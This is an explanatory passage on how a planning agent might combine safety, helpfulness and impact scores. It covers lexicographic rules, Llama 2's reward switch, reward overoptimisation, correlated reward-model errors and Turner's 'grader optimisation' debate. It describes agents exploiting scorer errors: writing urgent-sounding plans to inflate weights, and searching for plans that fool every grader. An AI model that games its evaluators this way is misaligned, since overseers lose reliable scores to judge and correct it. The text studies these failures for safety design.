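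Strict priority, also called a lexicographic rule, ranks plans by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. With safety first, the agent picks Plan C. With helpfulness first, it picks Plan A. The rule works without a common scale because it only compares scores on the same criterion. But scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so the lower criteria would rarely affect the choice. A plan with a safety score of 0.951 would beat one with 0.950 even if it freed no space.

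Treating close scores as ties can leave no best plan. Suppose safety differences of up to 0.05 count as ties, helpfulness breaks ties, and three plans score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 for safety and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for helpfulness. The second plan beats the first on helpfulness, and the third beats the second on helpfulness. But the first beats the third on safety, because their safety scores differ by 0.08, so each plan loses to one of the others.

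**Llama 2's switch.** In 2023, Meta combined floors with a kind of priority when it trained Llama 2, using the separate safety and helpfulness reward models mentioned earlier. For an answer with safety score $R_s$ and helpfulness score $R_h$, the combined score was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt was marked as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled the result for use in training. On an ordinary prompt, an answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.16 for safety would get a combined score of 0.9 before rescaling, but if its safety score dropped to 0.14, its combined score would be 0.14. On a risky prompt, helpfulness didn't count, so a useful safe answer had no advantage over an equally safe refusal.

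For the server plans, the switch would select Plan C if someone had marked the request as risky and Plan A otherwise, since every plan scores well above 0.15 for safety. The choice would therefore depend mostly on the marking. Meta used the switch to train a model that writes answers, where a sudden jump in the reward is less dangerous than in an agent about to delete files.

### Weights that depend on the situation

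Fixed weights may be too crude for an agent that does many kinds of work. Deleting old files is fine on a disk meant for temporary data and reckless on one that holds medical records. Developers could therefore train a network to choose the weights from a description of the context $c$:

$$\text{total}(p) = \sum_i w_i(c)\,s_i(p),$$

where $s_i(p)$ is plan $p$'s score on criterion $i$. LeCun's configurator would do something similar, and in Byrnes's account of the brain, hunger or nausea changes how much a predicted meal counts.

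The network that chooses the weights is another trained model that developers have to trust. One way to train it is to collect people's overall preferences between plans and adjust the weights until the totals predict those preferences. But Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed least on overall preferences, and separate scorers were meant partly to avoid asking for them. Bad weights could also lead to a bad choice even if the helpfulness, safety and impact scorers were perfect. On the server, the network could make the agent delete the files by raising the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 1.4.

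The danger is greater if the network also takes the plan as input. For example, the network might give helpfulness more weight when a plan includes the claim that the disk will fail within the hour. The planner could then raise its total by writing urgent-sounding plans. Two plans for the same task may also get different weights, so their totals can't be compared directly. Developers can reduce these risks by setting the weights before the planner proposes anything and limiting how far the weights can move. With the other weights fixed at 1, capping the helpfulness weight at 1.3 would keep the agent on Plan C.

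SafeDreamer adjusts only one weight, the one on predicted harm, so developers can inspect that single number and see why it changed.

If nobody knows the right weights, the agent can look for a plan that does reasonably well whatever the weights are. EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* presents a 2025 method by Thomas Weber that judges each option by its worst-case ratio. For the server, the agent would divide a plan's weighted total by the highest total available under the same weights, and find the weights that make this ratio lowest. Those weights always put everything on one criterion. The best available score is 0.95 on each of the three criteria, and Plan B's lowest score is 0.65, so its worst-case ratio is $0.65/0.95$, or 68 per cent. Plan A reaches 58 per cent, Plan D 53 and Plan C 42. Plan B is therefore the most robust choice, although the ratios would change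 if someone moved the zero of any scale.

### Do separate scores help people understand the agent?

A developer who sees only that Plan A scored 3.05 can't tell why it won. Reward decomposition shows how much each type of reward contributes to an action's value, often in a bar chart. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two kinds of explanation built on it. A reward difference explanation compares two actions on each type of reward, and a minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the essential reasons from that comparison.

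With double weight on helpfulness, Plan A beats Plan C by 1.10 on helpfulness and loses by 0.40 on safety and 0.35 on impact. The helpfulness lead is larger than the two losses combined, so the short explanation needs to mention only helpfulness. With equal weights, A's helpfulness lead is only 0.55, so Plan C wins. The explanation then needs to mention both safety and impact, because neither alone outweighs that lead.

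These explanations work for agents that add the scores together. An agent that sets minimum scores would instead need to report that Plan A fell below the safety minimum, and an agent with learned weights would also have to show the weights. The bars can also mislead if each score is estimated as though future actions will be chosen to maximize that score alone, because the agent may not be able to obtain all the displayed rewards together.

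User studies suggest that decomposed rewards can help people understand an agent, though less reliably than one might expect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people on an agent playing a strategy game. One group saw bars for each type of reward, another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choices, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

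*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found a clearer benefit when participants only had to identify which rewards mattered more to agents in a driving simulation and a Pac-Man game. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both. Summaries of the agents' behaviour helped only in Pac-Man. Adding them to the decomposition did not improve answers overall, though they seemed to help in the driving simulation when an agent valued two rewards almost equally.

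Showing what would have happened after a different action may be a better addition. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports two studies, with 115 and 49 participants after exclusions. Participants viewed four situations per agent, then judged which of two rewards the agent valued more. They saw the reward bars, a visual comparison of the agent's action with an alternative, or both. They did significantly better when they saw both.

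Both later papers asked people what the agent values, and reward bars come close to showing the answer. None of the three studies asked people to find a scorer that was wrong. Plan A's bars would show that helpfulness outweighed safety, but not that the safety scorer had missed the audit.

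## What happens when a planner searches hard for plans that score well?

A plan can get a high score because it is good or because a scorer overrates it, and every rule for combining scores selects for both. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is that one of them has a large error in its favour. The planner can end up with an overrated plan just by picking the highest score, even when the errors are random. It doesn't have to look for its critic's mistakes, as the capable agent that Byrnes worries about does.

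### How far the winning score overstates a plan

Suppose each plan has a true quality $V$, and the scorer returns $S = V + X$, where $X$ is an error unrelated to the plan's quality. Let both vary from plan to plan, each with a normal distribution that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to differences in score, so on average half of any high score is error:

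$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,S = \frac{S}{2}$$

Let $M_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest-scoring of $N$ plans has an average score of $\sqrt{2}\,M_N$ and an average true quality of $M_N/\sqrt{2}$.

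| Plans compared | Score of the winner | Its true quality | Overestimate | True quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this model, the true quality of the winning plan keeps rising as the search widens. The overestimate rises just as fast, which makes minimum scores unreliable. If a developer wants a safety level of at least 3 and requires a score of 3, the winners of both larger searches will usually pass, even though their true levels average below 3. The errors also make search less efficient. Picking the best of 100 plans with this scorer gives about the same true quality as picking the best of 16 with a perfect scorer.

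If every score is equally unreliable, the developer can halve them all, which removes the overestimate without changing which plan ranks first. But scorers are usually less reliable on unfamiliar plans. When a plan has score $S$ and the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of its true quality is $S/(1+\sigma^2)$. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with $\sigma = 0.5$, and an unfamiliar plan scores 3 with $\sigma = 2$. A planner that compares raw scores picks the unfamiliar plan, even though its expected quality is only 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the familiar one.

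### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely more than a few times their usual size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common, because their probability falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can eliminate all the gains from selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

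Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. The largest error will typically be a little over 10 among 100 plans and over 100 among 10,000 plans. With 10,000 plans, the largest error will often exceed the second-largest by tens of points. True quality still varies by only a few points, so it has almost no influence on which plan wins. As the planner considers more plans, the winner's true quality therefore rises at first and then falls back toward the average.

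Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent that accepts any plan with a score of at least $t$. If quality and error are independent, and the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of true quality, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Accepting only plans that score above an extremely high floor is therefore no better than picking a plan at random. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and true quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted plans grows without bound as the floor rises.

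To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The first model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the second model's scores on random text. A test of the first model on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found only modest scores. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the researchers could measure only the scores, not the errors in them. They also expect errors to depend on quality in practice, whereas the reassuring theorem assumes that they do not.

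A planner's world model can also cause huge errors. If the server agent's helpfulness score depends on how much space the world model predicts a plan will free, a model that occasionally confuses kilobytes with gigabytes would sometimes make predictions that are off by a factor of a million.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a light-tailed or bounded score prevents the catastrophic result. A scale from 0 to 1 limits each error, but bad plans can still outnumber good ones among the top scores. If one plan in 10,000 deserves a score of 1 and one in 1,000 gets it by mistake, a search over 10,000 plans will find about ten plans that got a 1 by mistake and one that deserved it.

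### Carrying out the plans that the planner rejected

An ordinary test runs only the plan the planner chose, so nobody learns whether another candidate would have done better. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, also ran the other candidates. They used JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, two published world models from papers LeCun co-authored.

These planners receive a picture of the goal. For each candidate action sequence, the world model predicts an internal representation of the final observation, and the score is the distance between that representation and that of the goal picture. Like SafeDreamer, these planners search in rounds, with each round building on the best sequences so far. They then carry out the average of the best-scoring sequences.

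The study covered four simulated tasks:

- PointMaze: move a ball through a U-shaped maze.
- Wall: go from one room to another through a door.
- Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a given position and angle.
- MetaWorld: move a robot arm's gripper to a point beyond a wall.

For each task, Zhang and Li collected four sets of 64 candidates in each of 144 starting situations. Two sets came from the planner's first and last rounds of search. The third came from recorded data, and the fourth consisted of simple hand-built movements, such as one action held throughout. They ran every candidate from the same starting state and measured how close it came to success.

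They then calculated the regret of the top-scored candidate, which is how much worse it turned out than the best candidate in its set. On their scale, 0 means that the score always picks the best candidate, and 1 means that it does no better than a random pick. These are the results for JEPA-WM with a small search:

| Task | Last round of search | First round | Recorded data | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
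| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

On the first three tasks, the score was clearly better than chance, but it was least reliable on the planner's own final candidates. The planner had already used the same score to select those candidates over several rounds, so they differed little in ways the score could detect. The normal model similarly predicts that two plans with identical scores will typically differ in true quality by about one standard deviation.

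On MetaWorld, the score was barely better than chance on the final candidates and far worse than chance on the recorded ones. In 26 per cent of the situations, at least one recorded sequence would have reached the goal, but the score never ranked a successful one first.

Zhang and Li next compared a small search, which scored 320 sequences per plan, with the planners' standard search, which scored 9,000. They ran every candidate from the final round without letting the planner revise its plan along the way. The percentages below are again for JEPA-WM, and this test did not include MetaWorld.

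| Task | Sequences scored | Some finalist succeeds | Top-scored finalist succeeds | Random finalist succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T | 320 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | 320 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall | 9,000 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

The wider search helped a great deal, so these planners had not reached the point where more search does harm. The score guided the search toward good sequences, but it was little help in choosing among the finalists. After the wider search, the top-scored finalist succeeded about as often as a random one. On PointMaze and Wall, always choosing the best finalist would still have raised success by 10 to 16 percentage points.

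Replanning can hide such mistakes. With the standard search on PointMaze, success rose from 77.1 per cent for a single plan to 91.0 per cent when the agent replanned after every planner action. Someone who saw only the second figure might overestimate how well the score identifies good plans. On Push-T, replanning did not explain the gains. When both methods scored the same total number of sequences, one large search succeeded in 70 of 144 situations, compared with 52 for repeated small searches.

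Zhang and Li also tested where the errors arise. They replaced the world model's prediction with the observation that each final candidate actually led to, and kept the rest of the score the same. On PointMaze, this cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from the world model. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, which means the distance itself was a poor measure of success.

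They then trained a new scorer for PointMaze, and its results suggest that testing scorers on fixed lists can be misleading. On a fixed set of candidates, it cut average regret from 2.64 to 1.33, here in the task's own units. Inside the planner, success fell from 33 of 48 situations to 28 when the new scorer chose among the planner's candidates, and to 21 when it guided the whole search. The sample is small, but the drop to 21 is hard to explain by chance.

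The new scorer had also learned a slightly different criterion from the task's. Across two versions of the scorer, the original planner succeeded in 28 cases where the new scorer's choice failed. In 25 of them, the new scorer's plan ended closer to the goal when measured by both speed and position, but the task counted only position.

### When more search makes the result worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured what happens when a language model's answers are optimised too hard for a learned score. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels. As the researchers optimised harder for the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell, an effect they call overoptimisation. Larger proxies and more training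 data reduced it.

The set-up made thousands of measurements practical, but a gold reward model may have weaknesses that human judges don't. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues later found that benchmark results for reward models correlate only weakly with how well language models perform after optimisation. Malik and colleagues' training experiments suggest the same. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how hard a planner can search before the scores become unreliable.

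### Scores that change each other's limits

A developer using several scorers might try to find the point at which each score stops being a useful guide, and never push any score past that point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that these points depend on one another.

Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures as a proxy for real quality.

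When the researchers trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaked the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to show how quality varied with both scores, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points. No training run had reached that exact pair, but using it as a target worked better than using the proxy points.

Their most successful method keeps the model close to its original behaviour while holding every score at its target:

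$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i^{\pi} = \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's choices have moved from the original's. The expected total for score $i$ is $v_i^\pi$, and the proxy point for that score is $\theta_i$. The weight on a score rises while the score is below its target and falls when the score is above it, so nobody has to set the weights in advance.

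This method reached higher quality than ordinary training with tuned fixed weights, and it was more stable when the researchers trained for three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10 per cent made the results worse. Another version was designed to maximise the scores without letting them exceed their targets, but it did less well, apparently because its training was unstable.

The researchers needed repeated access to their measure of real quality to find the targets, which developers usually lack. They also tested only two scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the constrained method as a baseline, but with a single reward model, so it can't show whether the interaction occurs elsewhere.

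A planner could use the same idea at decision time by capping each score. In the server example, doubling the weight on helpfulness makes Plan A win. Suppose tests showed that helpfulness scores above 0.80 no longer mean anything. Capping Plan A's 0.95 at 0.80 lowers its total from 3.05 to 2.75, so Plan B wins with 2.85. But if the limits interact, the developer would have to repeat the tests after adding or replacing any scorer.

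### Does a bad plan have to fool every scorer?

Leventov hoped that a bad plan would have to get past several quite different scoring models. That requires letting any one model block a plan. With a weighted sum of the scores, one model's very large overestimate can be enough to get a bad plan accepted.

Even with vetoes, the protection depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose three scorers each pass 1 per cent of bad plans, and the planner proposes 10,000 bad plans. If the errors are independent, the expected number that pass all three is

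$$10{,}000 \times 0.01^3 = 0.01.$$

Now suppose that 0.2 per cent of bad plans pass all three scorers for a shared reason, such as a confident mention of a backup that doesn't exist. Each scorer can still have an error rate of 1 per cent, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But about 20 of 10,000 bad plans now pass. If the planner also finds five good plans that pass, about 20 of the 25 passing plans are bad. Adding more scorers with the same weakness would not remove any of those 20.

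The world model is one source of shared mistakes, because its errors affect every scorer that relies on its predictions. In PointMaze, most of the regret came from the world model, and extra scorers would not have corrected its predictions.

Averaging several scorers of the same criterion has a similar limit. If each has an error variance of 1 and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ scorers has error variance

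$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

With 100 plans, using three scorers with independent errors instead of one raises the winning plan's true quality from 1.77 to 2.17. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three scorers raise it only to 1.94, and no number of scorers can raise it above 2.05. Adding scores for three different criteria doesn't bring this benefit, because each new scorer adds a new error along with a new quality. If the qualities and errors are independent and have equal variance, half of the winning total is still error.

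### Penalising disagreement

If scorers make different mistakes, their disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. One takes the average score and another the lowest. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

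Suppose five models give a plan scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the plan's final score is 0. Another plan gets 1.5 from all five models, so its variance is zero and its final score is 1.5. The first plan ranks higher on the average, but the second ranks higher under the other two rules.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. They picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The gold score eventually fell when they picked by the plain average, but not when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 75 per cent with the noisy labels and about 30 per cent with clean ones. When the researchers trained a language model on the scores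 instead of picking the best answer, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

Results were less encouraging with human preference data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. In one kind, the models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in their later training on preferences, while in the other, their initial training was separate too. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with separate initial training each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

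That diversity helped on a summarisation task. A larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one 90.0 per cent of the time when the ensemble's members had separate initial training, 87.3 per cent when they shared it, and 85.3 per cent when a single model made the selection.

Training a language model on the ensemble's scores exposed mistakes that all five members shared. Lists appeared in about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data, but in roughly half of the trained model's answers. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. No disagreement penalty would have caught these changes, because all five reward models scored them as improvements.

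Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the scoring models in an ensemble disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers but often extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. A planner that searches widely is more likely to reach plans that far from the data.

Separate networks may also add less diversity than their extra compute would suggest. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring heads on one shared network performed about as well as three full reward models. Sharing a network reduces the compute an ensemble needs, but the similar performance also suggests that the full models did not differ much.

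### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found strongly correlated errors even between models from different companies. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing every scorer with a better model could make the scorers less independent.

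*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting is close to what a world model does, so a second language model may share many of the prediction errors a developer hopes it will catch.

Shared errors can make a vote worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

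For judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula converts $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only about two independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten judges worth 3.51. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

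In all these studies, the models answered the same question. Scorers that judge different criteria might share fewer mistakes, because a plan wrongly scored as helpful won't necessarily be wrongly scored as safe. But the studies measured errors on ordinary test items, while a planner selects plans with unusually high scores. Shared errors could be much more common among those plans than the average correlation suggests.

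### Searching less, staying close and retraining

The simplest precaution is to compare fewer plans. In the example with shared mistakes, cutting the bad candidates from 10,000 to 100 lowers the expected number that pass from 20 to 0.2. Srivastava and colleagues' calendar planner did worse with four candidates than with three. But on Push-T, a single plan succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time with the small search and 67.4 per cent with the large one, so a fixed rule to search less would have lowered the success rate there. Developers have to measure real outcomes at several search sizes to find where the gains stop.

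Designers can also keep the planner close to familiar plans, usually by subtracting a penalty based on KL divergence from the score. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, preventing overoptimisation of a single reward model during training required a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough, and performance did not drop notably. The two precautions therefore seem to work better together.

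Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty, because KL measures the average change in behaviour and a rare change barely affects it. Suppose the original planner chooses a certain plan once in a million decisions, and the new one chooses it once in a thousand. The KL is about 0.006, much less than the 0.19 from always picking the better of two random plans. If the rare plan has a mistaken score of 100,000, the average score still rises by about 100. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a planner can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL.

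A hard restriction avoids that loophole. Hydra-MDP, for example, can only choose paths from a fixed list, however high another path might score. Another method, called quantilization, picks at random among the better-scoring familiar plans, which limits how often the agent selects a rare error.

Retraining the scorers on selected failures has had mixed results. Developers let the planner search, check the highest-scoring plans, label the bad ones and train the scorers again. Dai and colleagues used a similar process in their rounds of relabelling. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that extra training examples removed only a small part of the conflict between reward models and human judgement.

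Deliberate attacks are harder to train away. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites Ziegler and colleagues (2022), who could still exploit language models after extensive training against attacks. It also describes an attacker that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97 per cent of games. The attacker was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo combines a learned evaluation with search, much as a planning agent does, and more search made it harder to beat but did not remove the vulnerability.

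The FAR.AI essay adds that people's corrections help when the reward model keeps learning, but that the system under training may find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them. Developers need to repeat the search after every round of retraining, because the new scorer has errors of its own. The test should cover at least as many plans as the agent will search in practice. If one candidate plan in 5,000 is a bad plan that fools the scorers, a test of 100 candidates will miss the problem about 98 per cent of the time, while a search over 10,000 will find about two such plans.

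## Is it a mistake to build an agent that aims at high scores?

Any wide search can turn up plans that the scorers overrate, but an agent that wants high scores for their own sake gains from looking for such plans. In 2022, Alex Turner, who had earlier led the work on attainable utility preservation, argued that nobody should build such an agent, however good its scorers are. AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes each disputed parts of his argument in long public exchanges with him.

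Turner criticises a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They train a grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce and train the actor to find plans with the highest grades. If the training works perfectly, the actor aims for high grades and makes diamonds only when that is the best way to get high grades. If the grader would mistakenly give a useless plan a higher grade, the actor prefers that plan. Turner calls this grader optimisation.

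The actor doesn't have to tamper with anything. The grade could be hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. The actor can't interfere with Einstein, but it can look for a plan that would mislead him into rating it highly. Turner doesn't object to scoring an agent's behaviour during training. Rewards change how an agent makes decisions, but they don't necessarily make it want rewards.

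### Two children

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. One possible son, "evaluation-child", cares about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, so he picks the plan that his mental model of her rates highest. The other, "value-child", cares about hard work and good behavior themselves.

At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans that keep him near the teacher get slightly better ratings. He starts to work a little less. When he is much smarter, he discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because drawing them wouldn't get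 any work done.

Turner adds that a simpler goal would not help. He can't think of a grader for planting flowers or petting dogs that would withstand a superintelligent actor with a large range of real-world plans, and he concludes that the design is at fault rather than the goal. His related essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

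He doesn't object to comparing plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimiser. That person would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

Value-child can still be fooled. One commenter imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. The operation would kill him. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said value-child would have made a mistake he wanted to avoid, whereas evaluation-child looks for such errors. An agent that can think about its own planning should also avoid kinds of search likely to mislead it.

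Wei Dai, another participant, was less reassured, because people plan roughly as value-child does and still fall for scams and invent cults. An AI as competent as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and might come across dangerous ones just as often. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed.

### The advice against adding graders

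Turner tells developers not to try to fix the design by adding more graders or making the grader smarter. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates and are not based on experiments.

One commenter suggested an ensemble of graders with different training and information. The actor would look for plans that score well and that the graders agree on. This resembles the disagreement penalty that Coste and colleagues tested. Turner replied that the actor would still be trying to trick every grader, and the graders would have to resist. He thinks a design whose parts work against each other wastes effort even when the graders aren't tricked.

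His objection applies equally to scorers with different criteria. Even if each of the three scorers on the server can veto a plan, an agent that aims at high scores has a reason to keep looking for a bad plan that passes them all. The scorers' error rates on ordinary bad plans are weak evidence of how well they will judge the plans it finds.

Turner allows exceptions. For example, a grader that gives 1 to a single specified plan and 0 to everything else can't be fooled. The difficulty starts when developers want a plan they could not have written themselves.

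### Shah: values can be wrong too

Shah agrees that an agent which searches widely for high evaluations will tend to find the evaluator's errors, but he asks what to build instead. Somebody has to give value-child his values, and that can also go wrong. The mother might get a boy who values challenging work, enrols in increasingly hard courses, and gets worse grades as a result. Similarly, a trainer might reward an agent for making diamonds when it has only put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. This could teach the agent to value pictures, which it would then pursue with all its skill.

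Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a large collection of small influences on decisions. Someone who loses one of these influences, such as the habit of salivating at the word "candy", still likes candy. But a grader can fail completely if it hugely overrates a single plan. Shah replied that he was worried about wrong values, such as a love of pictures or of clear quartz, rather than values with a piece missing.

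Shah's reply shows that direct values can fail badly, but a grader can also have the wrong target. Other participants therefore argued that an agent aiming at grades has two gaps to close. The first, which is the only one value-child has, is between what people want and what the grader is meant to measure. The second is between what the grader is meant to measure and the grades it gives.

Shah doubts that the second gap adds much difficulty. He argues that trainers have to judge an agent's plans accurately to give it the right values, because otherwise they will reward the wrong plans. If they can judge plans accurately, they already have a good grader. He admits that this argument is loose, because training might need judgements that are right 80 per cent of the time, while a grader under attack might need to be right 99 per cent of the time. Turner's case depends largely on that difference,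 and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

Shah also argues that a grader can be imperfect as long as the agent it faces can't exploit its errors. He imagines a grader that is given all the reasoning behind a plan and rejects any plan to look for weaknesses in the grader. It would also reject plans that make the planner much more capable without improving the grader to match.

At one point, Turner guessed how difficult each of them thought the two approaches were:

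| Task | Agent that aims at grades | Agent with its own values |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the intended motivation | Turner: very, very hard; Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard; Shah: hard |
| Make that motivation lead to good outcomes | Turner: extremely hard; Shah: very hard | Turner: hard; Shah: hard |

If the guess is right, neither of them thought any of this was easy, and even Shah saw some disadvantage in aiming at grades.

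Charles Foster, who took Turner's side, argued that a good grader would have to restrain the agent at every moment, and the agent would not want the restraint to hold. Shah thought graders had an advantage over direct values. If people don't yet know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, a grader can give higher scores to plans that help them find out. By the end, the two agreed that neither approach was obviously better, though Foster still found direct values more promising.

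### Byrnes: which graders fail?

Byrnes thought that Turner's case was really against simple graders that never learn. He expects grader optimisation to fail catastrophically when the grader has some combination of these properties:

- People or some other simple process built it, and it did not develop gradually as the range of possible plans grew.
- It judges a plan by its eventual consequences and ignores other warning signs, such as whether the plan seems sketchy.
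- It has to judge a huge number of strange plans rather than a few familiar ones.

Some graders, like values, could tolerate small imperfections. For example, a grader that compares each plan with a billion stored examples could lose a few of them and work as before.

Byrnes also argued that direct values only hide the conflict. If an agent's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent may find what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds but the programmer considers an exploit.

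He then pointed out that Turner seemed to be discussing two different situations. In one, part of the agent proposes plans and another part grades them. In the other, the agent also has a concept of its own grader and plans to get high grades from it. In Byrnes's account of the brain, everyone does the first, because people act on thoughts with high valence. The second describes a hedonist, who thinks about how to raise the valence of his own thoughts.

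Turner replied that he had no objection to the first. After they talked, he blamed the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing. In December 2022, he added a clarification that an agent is a grader optimiser only if the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimises.

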